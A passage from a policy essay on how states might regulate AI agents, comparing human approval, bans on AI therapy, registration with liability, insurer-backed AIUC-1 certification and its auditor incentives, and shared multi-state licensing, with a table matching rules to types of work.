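A large operator would therefore want reviewers to hurry. If they spent ten seconds on each decision, 14 people could approve all 40,000 at about 11 cents per decision, but they would hardly be reading them. Even careful reviewers may stop looking for errors they seldom see. If one decision in 1,000 contains a serious error, someone who reviews 50 a day will see one about every 20 working days. A law that requires approval should limit how many decisions a person may approve in a day. It should also make the employer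 pay for missed errors, since the employer sets the pace.

Approval works well even when the model changes often, because the reviewer reads the decision no matter which model produced it. But it works only when the decision can wait. A doctor can check a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but nobody can approve each sentence of a debt collection call before the agent says it.

### Forbidding the work to AI

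Supporters of bans on AI therapy argue that a person in crisis is badly placed to judge advice, and that a wrong answer can be fatal. A therapist also has professional duties that software doesn't. A ban is the simplest rule to apply to an agent that changes often, because the state never has to decide whether a new version is good enough.

Sources disagree about which states have such bans. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight states with laws specifically about mental health chatbots. It adds Delaware and Utah and leaves out Colorado, whose restrictions are part of a broader law.

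The lists probably differ because some laws forbid AI to do a professional's work, while others only forbid it to claim to be a professional. Illinois forbids the work itself, although licensed therapists there may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. A chatbot that discloses it is software can still discuss treatment with a depressed user under a law that covers only claims. Colorado also restricts claims to be other licensed professionals, including dietitians and attorneys.

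A small company that built a therapy agent would lose its whole market in a state with a full ban. Some patients would also be worse off, especially those who can't find or afford a therapist. Many of them may use a general-purpose chatbot instead, which the laws may not cover because those laws focus on products designed or presented as mental health care. Twelve states reduce this danger somewhat by requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services.

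A permanent ban would also keep a state from learning whether AI therapy had become safe. A legislature could give the ban an end date and allow supervised trials until then, in which a therapist reads each conversation and can step in.

### A register with a responsible name and no test

Someone harmed by an agent may not know who ran it. A register solves this problem cheaply, and its supporters like that companies can start quickly and officials don't have to decide which software is good. A small operator might pay as little as $10 a year per agent, which is what Minnesota charges for each human collector. When an agent changed, the operator would only have to update its entry.

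But registering an agent doesn't make anyone liable for what it does. Suppose an insurer's agent tells a customer the wrong deadline for a claim, and the customer loses a $20,000 payment. If a careless employee had made this mistake, the employer would usually have to pay, even if it had trained the employee well. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. Software has no legal duties to break, so the insurer could argue that it owes nothing because it tested the agent carefully.

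O'Keefe would solve this by placing legal duties on agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights. Under a simpler rule, a court would ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe objects that agents may soon act in ways no person could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once, which would make the comparison difficult. For jobs that people already do, the simpler rule is probably enough, because a court can easily imagine an employee giving a customer the wrong deadline.

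A registration law should therefore make the registered party pay for its agent's mistakes as an employer would, and require a bond or insurance in case that party can't pay. Even then, registration would do little to prevent the first injury, so it works best when money can fully repair the harm.

### Private certificates backed by insurance

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to demand a safer agent, and it can change its requirements faster than a legislature can change the law. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to build a business on this idea. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a cofounder of Anthropic, and that it plans to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents.

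#### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, covers a particular agent or product rather than the whole company. According to the *Response to Consultation* that AIUC sent to an international financial body in July 2026, auditors accredited by AIUC check the company's safeguards and policies. AIUC tests the agent itself, reviews the auditors' work and decides whether to issue the certificate.

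Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for problems such as harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorized use of tools. The certificate lasts 12 months and typically takes four to ten weeks to get, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer service agents. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says the tests include thousands of prompts designed to make the agent misbehave.

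Like an agent license, AIUC-1 covers the finished agent, not just its underlying model. AIUC also recommends that banks reassess an agent after changes to its model, prompts, tools, memory, permissions or scale. This recommendation would cover all six of the collection agent's changes.

AIUC-1's rule for changes is looser. The certified company decides which changes need formal approval, chooses who approves them and keeps a record. AIUC suggests, for example, requiring approval for a new model or a 10% change in test performance. Under that threshold, a drop in an agent's score from 98% to 90% would be too small to require approval, even though the agent would be failing five times as often.

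The next outside test might then be three months away. In those 90 days, the collection agency's 400 copies of the agent would make 3.6 million calls. If an update raised the agent's serious error rate to 1%, it would make 36,000 serious errors before the next required outside test.

A person harmed by a certified agent would still have to claim against the company that used it. AIUC stresses that certification doesn't guarantee safety or shift responsibility. A small operator could save money by buying an agent from a vendor that already had a certificate, but AIUC warns that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set up the agent properly.

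#### Who pays the auditor

A company seeking AIUC-1 certification picks its own auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditors compete for repeat business, which may make them lenient. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Its staff help applicants fix problems before certification, according to a description published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

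AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would lose money when an agent it had certified caused losses. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. If it only arranged the insurance and another company paid the claims, AIUC would lose some future business when an agent failed, but it would not bear the full cost of the damage.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) checked websites that displayed trust seals against independent safety ratings. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved trust, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. AIUC-1 may avoid this problem because it involves much more testing. But if certification became easy, the operators of bad agents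 would have the most reason to apply.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent checks found that 59% did.

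The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which one mattered most.

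AIUC could assign each applicant an auditor, pay the auditor from a common fund and have a different firm repeat some of the tests. Without these changes, a state shouldn't treat AIUC's certificate as a substitute for its own test, although it could reasonably accept the logs and test records as evidence. The Gujarat results also support letting a licensing authority choose and pay the testers.

### Established companies and professions as rule makers

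Each option gives somebody a reason to shape the rules. Therapists gain customers from a ban on AI therapy, and doctors keep their fees if they have to approve every prescription. Lovén notes that a limited supply of licensed professionals can keep prices high even when AI makes the work very cheap. The Cicero bill's two-thirds vote is one attempt to stop professionals from using safety rules this way.

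Large companies are already helping to write the private rules. The consortium behind the AIUC-1 standard includes Salesforce, Oracle, JP Morgan and HubSpot, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a member. HubSpot could benefit from requirements that its agent-building platform already met and smaller competitors' products didn't. But these companies also know a lot about how agents fail, so a standard written without them might be worse.

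A licensing authority could make unfair rules easier to spot by giving its test to a sample of licensed people. If most experienced human collectors failed a requirement, the authority would have to explain why agents needed to meet it. It could also publish how much small and large applicants paid and how often they passed.

### Fifty licenses for one agent

An operator that works nationwide might need a license from every state. If each state required its own test of 3,000 calls, and each test cost $20,000 to grade, grading all 50 would cost $1 million, and a major model update could require repeating them all. If the states shared one test of 3,000 calls and each added 300 calls about its own law, grading would cost $120,000 in total.

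Operators probably can't rely on the courts to remove this burden. A federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a local license before treating patients there remotely, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. The court concluded that the rule fit a centuries-old tradition and did not require strict review under the First Amendment. The case concerned human doctors, but a state would probably cite it if an operator argued that an agent's advice was speech that no state could license.

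A single private certificate is valid everywhere, so an agent doesn't need a separate one for each state. States could get much of that benefit by sharing tests while keeping their own power to suspend an agent. Mortgage originators, for example, take a national test and then get licenses from individual states.

### Matching the rule to the work

A traveler who sees that an agent has booked a ticket to the wrong city can complain the same day and will often get a refund, so the state can leave such mistakes to ordinary consumer law. But a patient may not notice that an agent has renewed the wrong blood thinner until it causes bleeding, and a refund won't undo the injury. Someone needs to check prescription renewals beforehand, either by testing the agent or by reviewing each decision.

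How often an agent changes helps decide whether to test it or have a person review each of its decisions. If a test and its approval take six weeks and the operator makes a material change every month, the tested version will never be the current one. Reviewing each decision avoids this problem. Testing is better for large numbers of similar decisions and for live conversations, if the operator can keep a version in use for several months.

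The table applies this reasoning to common kinds of work. Its entries for material changes are rough assumptions because operators in the same trade differ.

| Type of work | Can the customer see an error? | Can someone undo it? | Material changes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel or shopping | Usually, within days | Usually, with a refund | Monthly or more | Existing consumer law, plus registration if operators are hard to trace |
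| Sorting a business's invoices | Yes, if its staff check the accounts | Usually | Monthly or more | Private certification and insurance |
| Small claims for damaged phones | Usually, from the payment | Yes, by reopening the claim | A few times a year | The company's existing license, with checks on a sample of claims |
| Large claims for damaged homes | Often not | Yes, but slowly | A few times a year | A licensed adjuster approves every refusal or reduced payment |
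| Debt collection calls | Threats, yes; a wrong balance, often not | Partly | A few times a year | Agent license |
| Renewing common prescriptions | Often not until it causes harm | Not always | A few times a year | Agent license after a supervised period |
| First prescriptions for serious illnesses | Rarely | Often not | Any | A doctor approves each one |
| Therapy for people in crisis | Rarely | Sometimes not | Any | A ban with an end date, except for supervised trials |

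The suggested rule can change as evidence accumulates. If doctors reviewed an agent's first prescriptions for one illness for two years and found almost no serious errors, that would be a good reason to offer the agent a license for that illness. An agent can also become unsuitable for a license. If the collection agency started rewriting its agent every month, the authority could no longer rely on its tests of the agent, and the agency would have to update the agent less often or go back to human callers.
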